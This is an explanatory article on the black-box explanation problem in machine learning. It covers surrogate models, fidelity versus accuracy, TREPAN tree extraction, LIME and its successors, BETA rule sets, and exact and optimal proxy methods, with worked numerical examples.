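# The Black-Box Explanation Problem: How People Can Learn from a Model They Cannot Read

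## What is the black-box explanation problem?

The black-box explanation problem is how to give people a usable account of a predictive model they cannot read. It arises mostly in machine learning, where a program fits a model to examples and no programmer writes out the steps. Many such models predict well, but even their builders cannot follow how they produce a given output. The usual remedy is a proxy, or surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the original and that people read in its place. Researchers have worked on proxies since the late 1980s, first for small neural networks and later for models of any type.

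A model here is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output. The description is a list of features, which for a loan applicant might be income, age and number of missed payments, and the output might be "will repay" or "will default". A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit a set of training examples, each of which pairs the features of a past case with the true answer. Because a program could fit these examples by storing them, developers hold back some examples as a test set. A model's accuracy is the share of test cases on which its output matches the true answer.

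Learning from examples is attractive because it works on tasks nobody knows how to program. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, mentions ALVINN, a system that learned to steer a motor vehicle, and GRAIL, which learned to recognize genes in DNA sequences. But because no person wrote down how to recognize a gene, there is no written method to consult afterwards, only the numbers the learning algorithm produced.

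### What makes a model a black box

*A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but uninterpretable by humans. So a model can be a black box because someone keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for people to understand.

Neural networks are the standard example of a model too complicated to read. A network is made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, applies a fixed function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. Anyone who has the file can see the weights and functions, but Craven gives several reasons why seeing them helps so little. First, there are too many weights. A typical network had hundreds or thousands in 1996, and today's large networks have vastly more. Second,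 the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. A higher income might raise the output for one applicant and lower it for another, so nobody can read off the effect of income by itself. Third, the units between input and output, called hidden units, seldom correspond to anything an expert in the subject would recognize. A network often encodes a meaningful idea as a pattern of activity across many hidden units, and each unit plays a part in many such patterns.

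An Austrian dispute shows how secrecy can keep people from understanding a model. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The firm did not give her meaningful information about the logic involved, so she could not tell whether the formula was complex or very simple.

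Disclosing an algorithm would end its secrecy but would not make it less complex. The Court of Justice held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, even a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure is not enough.

### Why people want an explanation

People demand explanations of black boxes when the results have consequences. Guidotti and colleagues are content to leave a program unexplained if it sorts pictures of cats and nothing depends on the result.

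Often a person wants to check a decision, as the Austrian customer did, and may well have good reason to. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least 50 points among three large US credit bureaus. Such a gap could cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. They infer that the scoring systems either have different, undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary.

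Developers and regulators want to find faults that a test set does not reveal. In a much-repeated story, which Guidotti and colleagues warn may be only hypothetical, an army trained a classifier to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It scored well on the test set but did badly in the field. The friendly tanks had been photographed on sunny days and the enemy tanks on overcast days, so the classifier had learned to distinguish the weather instead. Test accuracy could not reveal this because the test photographs had the same defect. Guidotti and colleagues also describe a real case, though it did not depend on a black box. In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to screen applicants. The application data made no reference to ethnicity, but the program used surnames and places of birth in a way that lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities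 getting an interview.

Scientists also want readable models because they can help with discovery. Craven writes that a learning system may find features and relationships whose importance no one had recognized, and that a readable form lets people review them. However, explaining how a model works and learning about the world from it are separate aims, and Guidotti and colleagues think they require different methods of analysis.

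### Readable models, and what an explanation is

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow the model itself. Researchers recognize only a few types. One is the decision tree, a series of questions about the features (is income below €20,000? has the applicant missed a payment?) in which each answer leads to another question or to a final output. Every path from the top of the tree to an output is a rule, "if these conditions hold, then this output", so a person can rewrite any tree as a set of rules.

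In a model that consists of rules from the start, a case can satisfy two rules that give different outputs, whereas in a tree each case reaches exactly one output. One way to settle such conflicts is to put the rules in order and use the first one that matches. But as Guidotti and colleagues point out, nobody can then understand a rule far down the list without taking account of all the rules above it.

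The remaining type is the linear formula, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A lender might add three points for every missed payment, subtract two for every year in the current job, and refuse anyone who scores above five. The sign of a weight shows whether the feature raises or lowers the output, and the size of the feature's contribution shows by how much.

These forms are readable only when they are small. A tree with thousands of branches may capture a decision procedure perfectly but be useless to a reader, and so may a linear formula with thousands of terms. These forms also suit some data more than others. A table has named columns that can appear in a rule, but an image reaches a model as a long list of pixel values, and a rule about the brightness of pixel 40,112 wouldn't help anyone understand the model.

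Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation as an "interface" between humans and a decision-maker that is "both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans". Either demand is easy to meet alone, but it is hard to meet both with one explanation. An exact copy of a neural network is a perfect proxy, but no one can read it. The statement "The bank turns down risky applicants" is easy to understand, but it would not help anybody predict the bank's next decision.

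The second demand, comprehensibility, also depends on who is reading and how much time they have. A user facing an imminent disaster needs an explanation simple enough to understand at once, while a loan officer may have an afternoon to study a fuller one. Experts in a subject sometimes prefer a larger model to a smaller one. A single number for a model can therefore only roughly measure how comprehensible it is to a particular reader.

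### The four problems

Guidotti and colleagues sort the research into four problems. To distinguish them, let *b* be the black box, *D* a dataset of cases, *c* a readable model, and *f* the procedure the explainer uses.

In model explanation, a procedure *f* takes the black box *b* and a set of cases *D* and produces a readable model *c* that imitates *b* over its whole range of inputs, written *f*(*b*, *D*) = *c*. The result is a global explanation. In the lending example, it might be a list of a dozen rules that reproduces nearly all of the bank's decisions.

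Outcome explanation has the same form, *f*(*b*, *D*) = *c*, but the readable model *c* has to imitate *b* only around one case, and the explanation is the part of *c* that applies to that case. An example of such a local explanation is "the bank refused this applicant because her income is below €20,000 and she has missed two payments". One reason to explain a single case instead of the whole model is that the boundary between acceptance and refusal may be very complicated overall but simple near any one case. Guidotti, Monreale and Pedreschi adopt this as a working assumption in *The AI Black Box Explanation Problem*. It is plausible, but not guaranteed for a given model or case.

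Model inspection is *f*(*b*, *D*) = *v*, where *v* is a picture or text that shows some property of the black box. A typical example is a graph of how the output changes as income rises. Inspection does not produce a substitute model, so it only loosely fits the definition of an explanation as a proxy. The graph can be informative, but nobody can run new applicants through it and count how often it agrees with the bank.

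Transparent box design uses no black box. A learning algorithm *L* takes the data *D* and returns a readable model *c*, written *L*(*D*) = *c*. Researchers disagree about whether such models can be accurate enough to make black boxes unnecessary.

The notation follows the preprint by Guidotti and colleagues, in which *D* contains both the cases and their true answers. The published version defines the explanation problems with the cases alone. This change matters because a proxy can use the black box's output for every case and does not need the true answers.

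Model explanation and transparent design both end with a readable model fitted to data, but the two models have to get different things right. In transparent design, the model has to be right about the cases themselves, and it is its own explanation. In model explanation, as in the other two problems grouped with it, a black box already exists and may already be making decisions, and the explanation has to match the box's behaviour, including its mistakes. Suppose a bank uses a neural network, and an outsider trains a simple decision tree on public data about loans. The tree may predict defaults very well, but it cannot explain why the network refused a particular applicant, because nothing in the tree's construction ties it to the network. Guidotti and colleagues note that the data behind a black box are generally unknown in real life, so the outsider often could not even train the tree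 on the same data as the network.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A proxy is meant to reproduce the black box's outputs, so it needs to be scored on fidelity rather than accuracy, which compares outputs with the true answers. Fidelity is the percentage of inputs, in some stated set, on which the proxy and the black box agree.

Take 100 test cases with two possible outputs, "repay" and "default". The black box is right on 90 of them. The proxy disagrees with the black box on 5 cases, and 2 of these 5 are cases that the black box got wrong. With only two possible outputs, a proxy that departs from a wrong answer must land on the right one. All 100 cases then fall into place:

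| | Proxy agrees with the black box | Proxy disagrees with the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black box is right | 87 (both right) | 3 (proxy wrong) |
| Black box is wrong | 8 (both wrong) | 2 (proxy right) |

The proxy's fidelity is 87 + 8 = 95%. Its accuracy is 87 + 2 = 89%.

The proxy's fidelity and accuracy constrain each other only loosely. If all 5 disagreements had fallen on the black box's errors, the proxy would have been 95% accurate, and so better than the model it imitates. If none had, it would have been 85% accurate, with the same 95% fidelity. The 2 cases in which the proxy corrects the black box help someone who wants to predict defaults, but they misrepresent what the black box does, just as the other 3 disagreements do.

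High accuracy does not guarantee equally high fidelity. A readable model trained separately might also be right on 90 of the 100 cases. If its 10 errors are on different cases from the black box's 10, the two models disagree on 20 cases, and the readable model's fidelity is only 80%.

Fidelity is also limited because it measures only whether outputs match, regardless of how each model reached them. If nearly all low-income applicants live in the same districts, a proxy that uses only the district may match a black box that uses only income. The proxy would score well but mislead readers about what matters to the decision. Faithfulness is the broader requirement that an explanation reflect what the black box does and depends on.

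### From rule extraction to the surveys of 2018

People were using one model to describe another before the phrase "black-box explanation" existed. The practice began with expert systems, programs that made diagnoses by applying rules that engineers had extracted from human specialists, a slow and expensive process. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems*, proposed replacing the rules with a small neural network ("connectionist" is an older term for this approach) that learns from examples. He demonstrated it on an imaginary lemonade factory with eight gauges and nine possible diagnoses. The system's entire knowledge was a table of 81 whole numbers. Yet the program, MACIE, justified its conclusions with if-then rules, "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base". This example illustrates the black-box explanation problem because the rules describe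 the network but are not part of it.

Craven gives an example of a network small enough to work through by hand. It has five yes/no inputs, *x*1 to *x*5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it outputs "yes" when the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 9. By one rule, the output is "yes" if *x*1 and *x*2 are true and *x*5 is false. The weights of *x*1 and *x*2 add up to 10, and neither *x*3 nor *x*4 can lower the total, so their values don't matter. The rule needs the condition on *x*5 because a true *x*5 can bring the total down to 6. By the other two rules, the output is "yes" if *x*1, *x*2 and *x*3 are all true, or if *x*1 and *x*3 are true and *x*5 is false. Together the three rules match the network on all 32 possible inputs, and a person can read them in a few seconds.

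Perfect fidelity is hard to maintain as the number of features grows. A rule may require a feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so *n* yes/no features allow 3ⁿ possible rules, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 features. One of the first extraction methods, which Saito and Nakano published in 1988, narrowed the search by capping the number of conditions in a rule and considering only combinations of conditions that had occurred in the training data. It tested each candidate rule by feeding matching inputs to the network and checking the output. The cap helped keep the search manageable but reduced fidelity because, as Craven explains, the method could accept a rule that was too general to hold for the network.

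By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need sorting. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that without some capacity for explanation, trained networks might not realize their full potential. They also drew up the classification that most later surveys of the subject have followed. Its most influential part concerns how far a method looks into the network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, give the definitions. Decompositional methods write rules for each unit in terms of the units that feed into it, and then combine these into rules that run from the inputs to the final output. They have to assume that each unit is, in effect, either on or off, which is not true of every network. Pedagogical methods leave the network closed, and describe its outputs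 in terms of its inputs. Eclectic methods examine the units but produce only rules from input to output. (Readers of the older literature should beware of one trap. Craven calls the unit-by-unit methods "local" and the others "global", whereas a local explanation now means an account of one output.)

The pedagogical approach proved easier to apply to other kinds of models. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* credits Craven and Shavlik with introducing it in 1994 by "viewing rule extraction as a learning task" in which the target is the function the network computes.

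*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) points out that the approach works on any model because it uses nothing specific to networks. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) built on it with TREPAN, a program that turns a network into a decision tree. A year later, Craven defined the task of rule extraction as producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". The 2018 definition is nearly the same, with "black box" in place of "network".

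El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found many from the 1990s, a decline afterwards and a revival in recent years. They suspect the decline followed a general loss of interest in neural networks. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, extended the 1995 classification to further kinds of network and asked for a consistent theory to replace "a disparate collection of empirical results". Twenty years later, Guidotti and colleagues still complained that results were scattered and ad hoc. By then there was more pressure to fix this, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has clauses on automated decisions, had become law in May 2018. Guidotti and colleagues kept the old division under a new name, calling a method "generalizable" if it only queries the black box and not generalizable if it relies on the internals of one type of model.

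### What the explainer has access to

Query access means being able to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Most of the literature assumes the explainer has it. Guidotti and colleagues ask whether the explainer can query the black box at will or has only a fixed record of past decisions, and whether the explainer knows all the features the model uses or only some. They set both questions aside because they found too little published work on them.

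Access to the model and its inputs greatly affects what an explainer can learn. With free queries, an explainer can change one applicant's income, hold everything else constant and see whether the output changes. A fixed record contains only the combinations that occurred. If nearly all the well-paid applicants in a bank's files have also held their jobs for a long time, the explainer cannot tell from the files which of the two facts the model relies on. A proxy that uses income and one that uses job tenure may fit the files equally well. Similarly, if the model uses an applicant's address and the explainer cannot see it, a proxy will attribute the effect of the address to whichever visible features correlate with it.

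When an explainer can query the model freely, it can be difficult to choose which inputs to try. Random changes to a row in a table of applicants can produce an applicant who could not exist. The risk is greater with images and text, since researchers have found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network label a picture as something else. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that, in theory, explanation methods for images and text should not rely on completely random changes to the input, but observe that some do in practice.

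Access to the training data varies too. Craven could assume that anyone explaining a network had both the network and its training data, which is reasonable for a researcher who trained the network. The Austrian phone customer had neither, and she had only one past decision to learn from. The Court of Justice suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. Working that out requires querying the scoring system, which the company can do but she cannot. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much of it she may see.

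## How is a readable proxy built from a black box?

Anyone who can query a black box can train a proxy for it by collecting inputs, recording the black box's output for each, and fitting a readable model to these pairs. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the inputs and how much of the black box's behaviour they try to match.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's program for turning networks into decision trees, needs query access to the network and its training data. It starts by replacing the true answer in every training example with the network's output. If the network classifies a sick patient as healthy, TREPAN takes "healthy" as the correct answer.

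From there TREPAN works much like C4.5, at the time a standard program for growing trees from data. C4.5 finds the question that best separates the examples by output, divides them by their answers, and repeats the process on each group, so the groups keep shrinking. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets describes 303 heart patients. With a tenth of them held back for testing, if a tree has eight nodes at its fourth level, C4.5 has to choose each question there based on about 34 patients on average, and a pattern among so few patients can easily be due to chance.

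TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating more cases. Before it chooses a question for a node, it makes sure it has at least 1,000 cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node. If only 34 training examples do, it generates another 966 and gets their labels from the network, which Craven and Shavlik call an oracle.

To generate a case, TREPAN draws a random value for each feature, within the limits that the path sets. Values that are common in the training data come up more often, so the tree is fitted mostly to the kinds of cases the network is likely to receive. But because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job.

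C4.5 finishes one branch before it starts the next. TREPAN instead always expands the node *n* with the highest value of

reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach(*n*) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at *n*, and fidelity(*n*) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that the tree currently gets wrong at that node. Suppose 40% of cases reach one node, where the tree and the network agree on 95% of them, and 10% reach another, where they agree on only 60%. The products are 0.02 and 0.04, so TREPAN expands the less visited node first. Craven later found that growing the tree one level at a time gave nearly the same fidelity on six tasks. The practical benefit of the best-first order is that a user can stop the tree at whatever size they like.

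A TREPAN tree can combine several conditions in a single question, called "*m*-of-*n*" because the answer is yes when at least *m* of the *n* conditions are true. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who meets at least two of these three conditions: an income below €20,000, a missed payment, and less than a year in the current job. A tree limited to one feature per question needs five questions to express this rule. TREPAN builds an *m*-of-*n* question by starting with the best single condition and adding others one by one. Each addition either leaves *m* unchanged or raises it by one, and TREPAN accepts it only if the new question separates the network's outputs better.

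TREPAN stops splitting a node once there is strong evidence that the network gives nearly all cases there the same output. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases do. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 cases, all with the same output, are enough. Craven and Shavlik also capped each tree at 15 questions, because a faithful description of some networks would be too large to read.

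### What the extracted trees achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, identifying the party of a member of the US Congress from 15 votes, recognizing promoters (the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene), and recognizing the regions of DNA that code for proteins.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
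|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The numbers of questions are averages over several runs. They make TREPAN's trees look somewhat simpler than they are, because its questions are longer. If we count every condition in each question, TREPAN's heart and voting trees are about as large as C4.5's, its promoter tree is twice as large (23.8 conditions against 11.2), and only its protein-coding tree is much smaller (36 against 155). These counts are also only a rough measure of how well a person would understand the tree.

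On promoters, the extracted tree matched the true answers slightly more often than it matched the network. It was a decent predictor, but of the four trees it was the least faithful to its network.

TREPAN and C4.5 started from the same data, but TREPAN's extracted trees were more accurate on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. The *m*-of-*n* questions don't explain the difference. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which grows trees with such questions directly from the data, and it was less accurate than TREPAN on all four tasks (it scored 74.6% on heart disease, for example).

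A better explanation is that the network had found a pattern that the ordinary tree-growing algorithms missed, and TREPAN could use the network to label as many new cases as it needed. Those labels add no information about hearts or DNA beyond what the network had already extracted from the data, and they include its mistakes. We should therefore not expect an extracted tree to beat an ordinary one unless the network does too. Craven writes that he chose his tasks because networks did better on them, so the table doesn't show how often extracted trees beat ordinary ones in general.

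Craven also tested TREPAN without queries, leaving it only the relabelled training examples. Fidelity was clearly worse on three of six tasks and hardly changed on two, one of which was protein coding, where the 20,000 training examples left less need for more. On the remaining task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, TREPAN did considerably better without queries. Many of the telephone features depend on one another, but TREPAN drew each feature separately when making up cases to query, so it had been learning from misleading cases. More queries therefore help only if the made-up cases are enough like real ones.

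In another experiment, Craven applied TREPAN to a network that controlled elevators in a simulated building. The resulting tree had only four questions and chose the same action as the network in about 90% of situations. They disagreed mostly when the network rated "stop" and "continue" almost equally.

### The general objective

TREPAN looks for a tree that is both faithful and small. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey, write this aim as a single formula that covers proxies of any kind. Let *b* be the black box and *G* a set of readable models, such as all decision trees on the given features. The best proxy is the *g* in *G* that minimizes

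*L*(*g*, *b*) + λ*R*(*g*).

*L* measures how much *g* disagrees with *b* on a set of inputs. *R* measures the complexity of *g*, for instance by counting the leaves of a tree (the end points, which hold the outputs). The number λ sets how much extra disagreement the user will accept for a simpler model.

For example, suppose one tree has 5 leaves and disagrees with the black box on 12% of inputs, while another has 20 leaves and disagrees on 4%. With λ = 0.01, the small tree scores 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 and the large one 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, so we choose the small tree. With λ = 0.002, the scores are 0.13 and 0.08, so we choose the large one. The right λ depends on the reader and on what they need the proxy for. Many methods, including TREPAN, set a hard limit on size instead of choosing λ.

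The formula also doesn't specify which inputs count. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same objective but makes the set of inputs an explicit part of it. The proxy is global if *L* covers all the inputs the black box is likely to receive, and local if *L* covers only inputs near one case.

### Local proxies and LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used method for building local proxies. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it only queries the black box, so it works on any type of model.

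Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and someone wants to know why it put a particular post under atheism. LIME first represents the post as a list of the words it contains, which a person can read even if the classifier uses a more obscure representation. It then makes thousands of altered copies of the post by deleting words at random, and records the classifier's output for each copy.

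LIME gives each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so closer copies count for more. Finally, it picks a small number of words and fits a linear formula using only those words, giving priority to the heavily weighted copies. A positive coefficient means the word's presence pushes the output towards "atheism", and a negative one means it pushes the other way. LIME treats images similarly, but greys out patches of the picture instead of deleting words.

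We can follow the arithmetic on a black box with two numerical features, *b*(*x*1, *x*2) = *x*1·*x*2. Its output at (1, 2) is 2. To explain this output, we query four points around (1, 2):

| | *x*2 = 1.9 | *x*2 = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*1 = 0.9 | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| *x*1 = 1.1 | 2.09 | 2.31 |

All four points are equally far from (1, 2), so they get equal weight. When *x*1 rises by 0.2, the average output rises from 1.80 to 2.20, which gives *x*1 a weight of 2. When *x*2 rises by 0.2, the average rises from 1.90 to 2.10, which gives *x*2 a weight of 1. The average of all four outputs is 2, and this fixes the constant. The local proxy is

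*g* = 2*x*1 + *x*2 − 2.

The proxy is exact at (1, 2) and off by 0.01 at each of the four queried points, but at (3, 3) it gives 7 while the black box gives 9. The size of its error at any point is |(*x*1 − 1)(*x*2 − 2)|, so there is no error when only one feature changes, and the error grows as both move away from (1, 2). The weights also depend on where the proxy is built. Near (2, 1), the same procedure gives *x*1 + 2*x*2 − 2, in which *x*2 matters more than *x*1. Someone who reads one of these formulas as a description of the whole black box will be wrong about which feature matters more in many other cases.

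Even so, local explanations can reveal serious faults. The newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of held-back posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%.

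In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the pictures a second time may account for part of the change, but its size suggests that the explanations helped.

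### Where a linear fit falls short

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the features in its readable description. If a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour covers the whole image. LIME's linear formula may also fit badly, even close to the case being explained, if the black box is strongly nonlinear there. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's random sampling of altered copies also adds uncertainty to the explanation.

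Researchers have tried to improve both the sampling and the formula. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) changes both with HF-LIME, a method for tables of numbers. LIME samples widely and then gives distant points little weight. Shrestha and colleagues consider its default neighbourhood too wide to be truly local. HF-LIME draws its points from a ball around the case, so nearly all its queries are relevant to that case.

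HF-LIME then fits a formula made of hinges. A hinge is zero up to some threshold and rises in a straight line after it, so it can express a rule like "income makes no difference until €30,000". The formula can also multiply hinges for different features together. In the example above, adding the term max(0, *x*1 − 1) × max(0, *x*2 − 2) to the linear proxy would correct its answer at (3, 3) from 7 to 9, because the term equals 2 × 1 = 2 there.

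Shrestha and colleagues compared methods on five datasets, three types of black box and six neighbourhood widths. They measured the typical gap between the proxy's output and the black box's as a root mean square error. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. With a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on wine data, and LIME's default width, the error fell from 0.376 with LIME to 0.065 with HF-LIME. Since the outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, an error of 0.376 means the linear proxy hardly described the black box.

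Much of the improvement comes from the sampling. LEMON, a 2023 method that samples from a ball but keeps the linear formula, already had 47% less error than LIME. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, although LEMON did better in 2 of the 90 comparisons. Shrestha and colleagues say that hinges are about as easy to interpret as a linear formula, but they measured only error and did not test this on readers. We doubt the claim holds when the formula contains products of hinges.

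The proxy can also be a quadratic formula or a small decision tree instead of a linear formula. LORE uses a tree, so it can explain a decision with a rule.

### From local explanations to a global one

A local proxy covers one case, and people don't have time to read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, which picks a few local explanations to represent the whole model. It scores each feature by its weight across all the explanations. Then it picks explanations one at a time, always taking the one whose features not yet shown have the highest total score. This guarantees that the combined score of the features shown is at least 63% of the best possible for that number of explanations.

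To test it, they asked people with no training in machine learning to look at ten explanations from the newsgroup classifier and mark words it should ignore. After three rounds of marking and retraining, which took each line of participants just under 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages. Explanations chosen by SP-LIME improved it more than explanations chosen at random.

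But a selection of local explanations is still not a global proxy. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) object in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* that such a selection doesn't make clear which local model applies to which inputs. A reader with a new case would not know which formula to use.

One remedy is to blend the local models. Yao and colleagues describe a scheme in which the global output is a weighted average of the local outputs, with weights that depend on where the input lies. For the black box *x*1·*x*2, the local proxy near (3, 3) is 3*x*1 + 3*x*2 − 9. A blend of this with the proxy near (1, 2) can be exact at both points. Halfway between them, at (2, 2.5), both formulas give 4.5, so the blend does too, but the true output is 5. The blend is more faithful than either formula alone, but the reader has to keep track of several formulas and their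 weights.

Local rules are easier to combine, because each rule includes the conditions under which it applies. Suppose that under one local rule, a bank refuses applicants with an income below €20,000 and at least two missed payments, and under another, it refuses those with an income below €22,000 and at least three. The two could be merged into "income below €22,000 and at least two missed payments". The merged rule also covers people with an income of €21,000 and exactly two missed payments, whom neither local rule covers. An explainer has to query the black box about such people before accepting the merged rule. If the bank would lend to them, the merged rule is simpler but less faithful, and whether to accept it depends on the choice of λ.

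### Rules for the whole model

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid the problem of merging by searching for a complete set of rules from the start. Their method, BETA, produces rules on two levels. An outer rule picks out a group of cases, and the inner rules describe how the black box behaves within that group. In one of their examples, for a neural network that diagnoses depression, an outer rule selects men under 50. One of its inner rules is that the network outputs "depression" if the patient has been depressed before and now has insomnia, melancholy and tiredness. The rules have no order, so a reader can understand each one without reading those above it.

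BETA starts with a large pool of candidate conditions that occur often in the data. It then searches for a selection of rules that scores well on five counts:

- few conditions in total
- few features that appear in both an outer rule and its inner rules
- few cases that satisfy more than one rule
- many cases that satisfy at least one rule
- few cases on which a rule disagrees with the black box.

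The user caps the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. If a case satisfies no rule, BETA assigns it the most common output among all cases that satisfy no rule. If a case satisfies several rules, BETA uses the one that agrees with the black box most often.

Finding the best selection is computationally very hard, so BETA improves a selection step by step, by deleting or exchanging rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the result gets at least about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weak because even a selection with no rules can meet it. Each penalty enters the score as a large constant minus the penalty, and a selection with no rules has no conditions, overlaps or disagreements, so it gets the maximum on four of the score's five terms. If the five terms had equal weights, it would score more than half of the maximum, so the case for BETA has to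 rest on its experiments.

The experiments used the records of about 33,000 people and a five-layer neural network. With 5 groups, BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of cases, while LIME needed about 20 neighbourhoods to do as well. BETA also reached about 85% when its rules averaged 10 conditions, which is still a lot for one rule, but the rival methods needed at least 20.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also gave 33 people a set of rules from BETA or from one of two rival methods, and asked them five questions about how the network would classify certain patients. Those with BETA's rules answered 94.5% of the questions correctly and took an average of 160 seconds per question. Those with the rival methods' rules answered 89.2% and 83.7% correctly, and took 231 and 369 seconds. In a further test with 11 people, the outer rules used the features that the question was about, such as smoking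 and exercise. Accuracy rose to 98.3% and the average time fell to 78 seconds. The groups were small, but the gain in speed was large, and it makes sense that people find an answer sooner when the rules are organized around their question.

The same team developed this last idea in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019). The user names features of interest, and the program builds its outer rules from only those features. A doctor who asks about age and one who asks about smoking will therefore get different explanations of the same black box.

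### Searching for the best possible proxy

TREPAN, like C4.5, chooses one question at a time and never revises its choice. This greedy approach can miss good trees. Suppose a black box outputs "yes" when exactly one of two conditions is true. Knowing only one condition doesn't help predict the output, which is "yes" half the time whether that condition holds or not. A greedy program that considers one condition at a time therefore has no basis for choosing either, although a tree that asks about both would match the black box exactly.

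Exact methods find the best tree or rule list up to some size and prove that no better one exists. They don't have to examine every tree. If a partly built tree already makes so many errors that no completion could beat the best tree found so far, the program can discard all its completions at once. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for one major class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware.

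Several advances date from 2025. Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT searches the upper levels of a tree exactly and finishes the lower levels greedily, which is much faster and gives nearly optimal trees. Brita and colleagues developed an exact method for numerical features, which are difficult because they have so many possible thresholds. Röber and colleagues build sets of rules from large datasets by generating new rules only when they would improve the result.

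Nearly all this work is about learning from true answers. Vidal and Ferry note that the same programs could produce proxies if given the black box's outputs instead. Several studies have found that optimal trees are a few percentage points more accurate on new cases than greedy ones, but optimal proxies may not gain as much in fidelity. The proof of optimality also applies only to the inputs in the dataset, so a tree that is the best possible match to a black box on 10,000 queried cases may still differ from it elsewhere.

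### Proxies that match everywhere

For some black boxes, people can build a proxy that gives the same output on every input. The best-studied examples are random forests and other models that combine many trees. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, and the thresholds from all the trees divide the inputs into rectangular regions within which the model's output is constant. If a model uses two features, with three thresholds on one and four on the other, there are 4 × 5 = 20 regions, and a proxy that matches the model in all 20 matches it everywhere.

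Vidal and Schiffer used this fact in 2020 to turn a whole forest into one "born-again" tree, the smallest tree that computes the same function. Their algorithm finds the best trees for small regions and combines them into trees for larger ones. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion boxes, which makes the search difficult. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is computationally hard in general. The smallest exact tree may also be too large to read.

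Emine and colleagues (2025) remove as many trees from a forest as they can without changing any of its outputs. Their program finds a small set of reweighted trees that agrees with the original forest on a list of inputs. It then searches for an input on which the two differ, adds it to the list, and starts again. When no such input exists, the smaller forest gives the same output as the original on every input, but it may still have too many trees for a person to follow.

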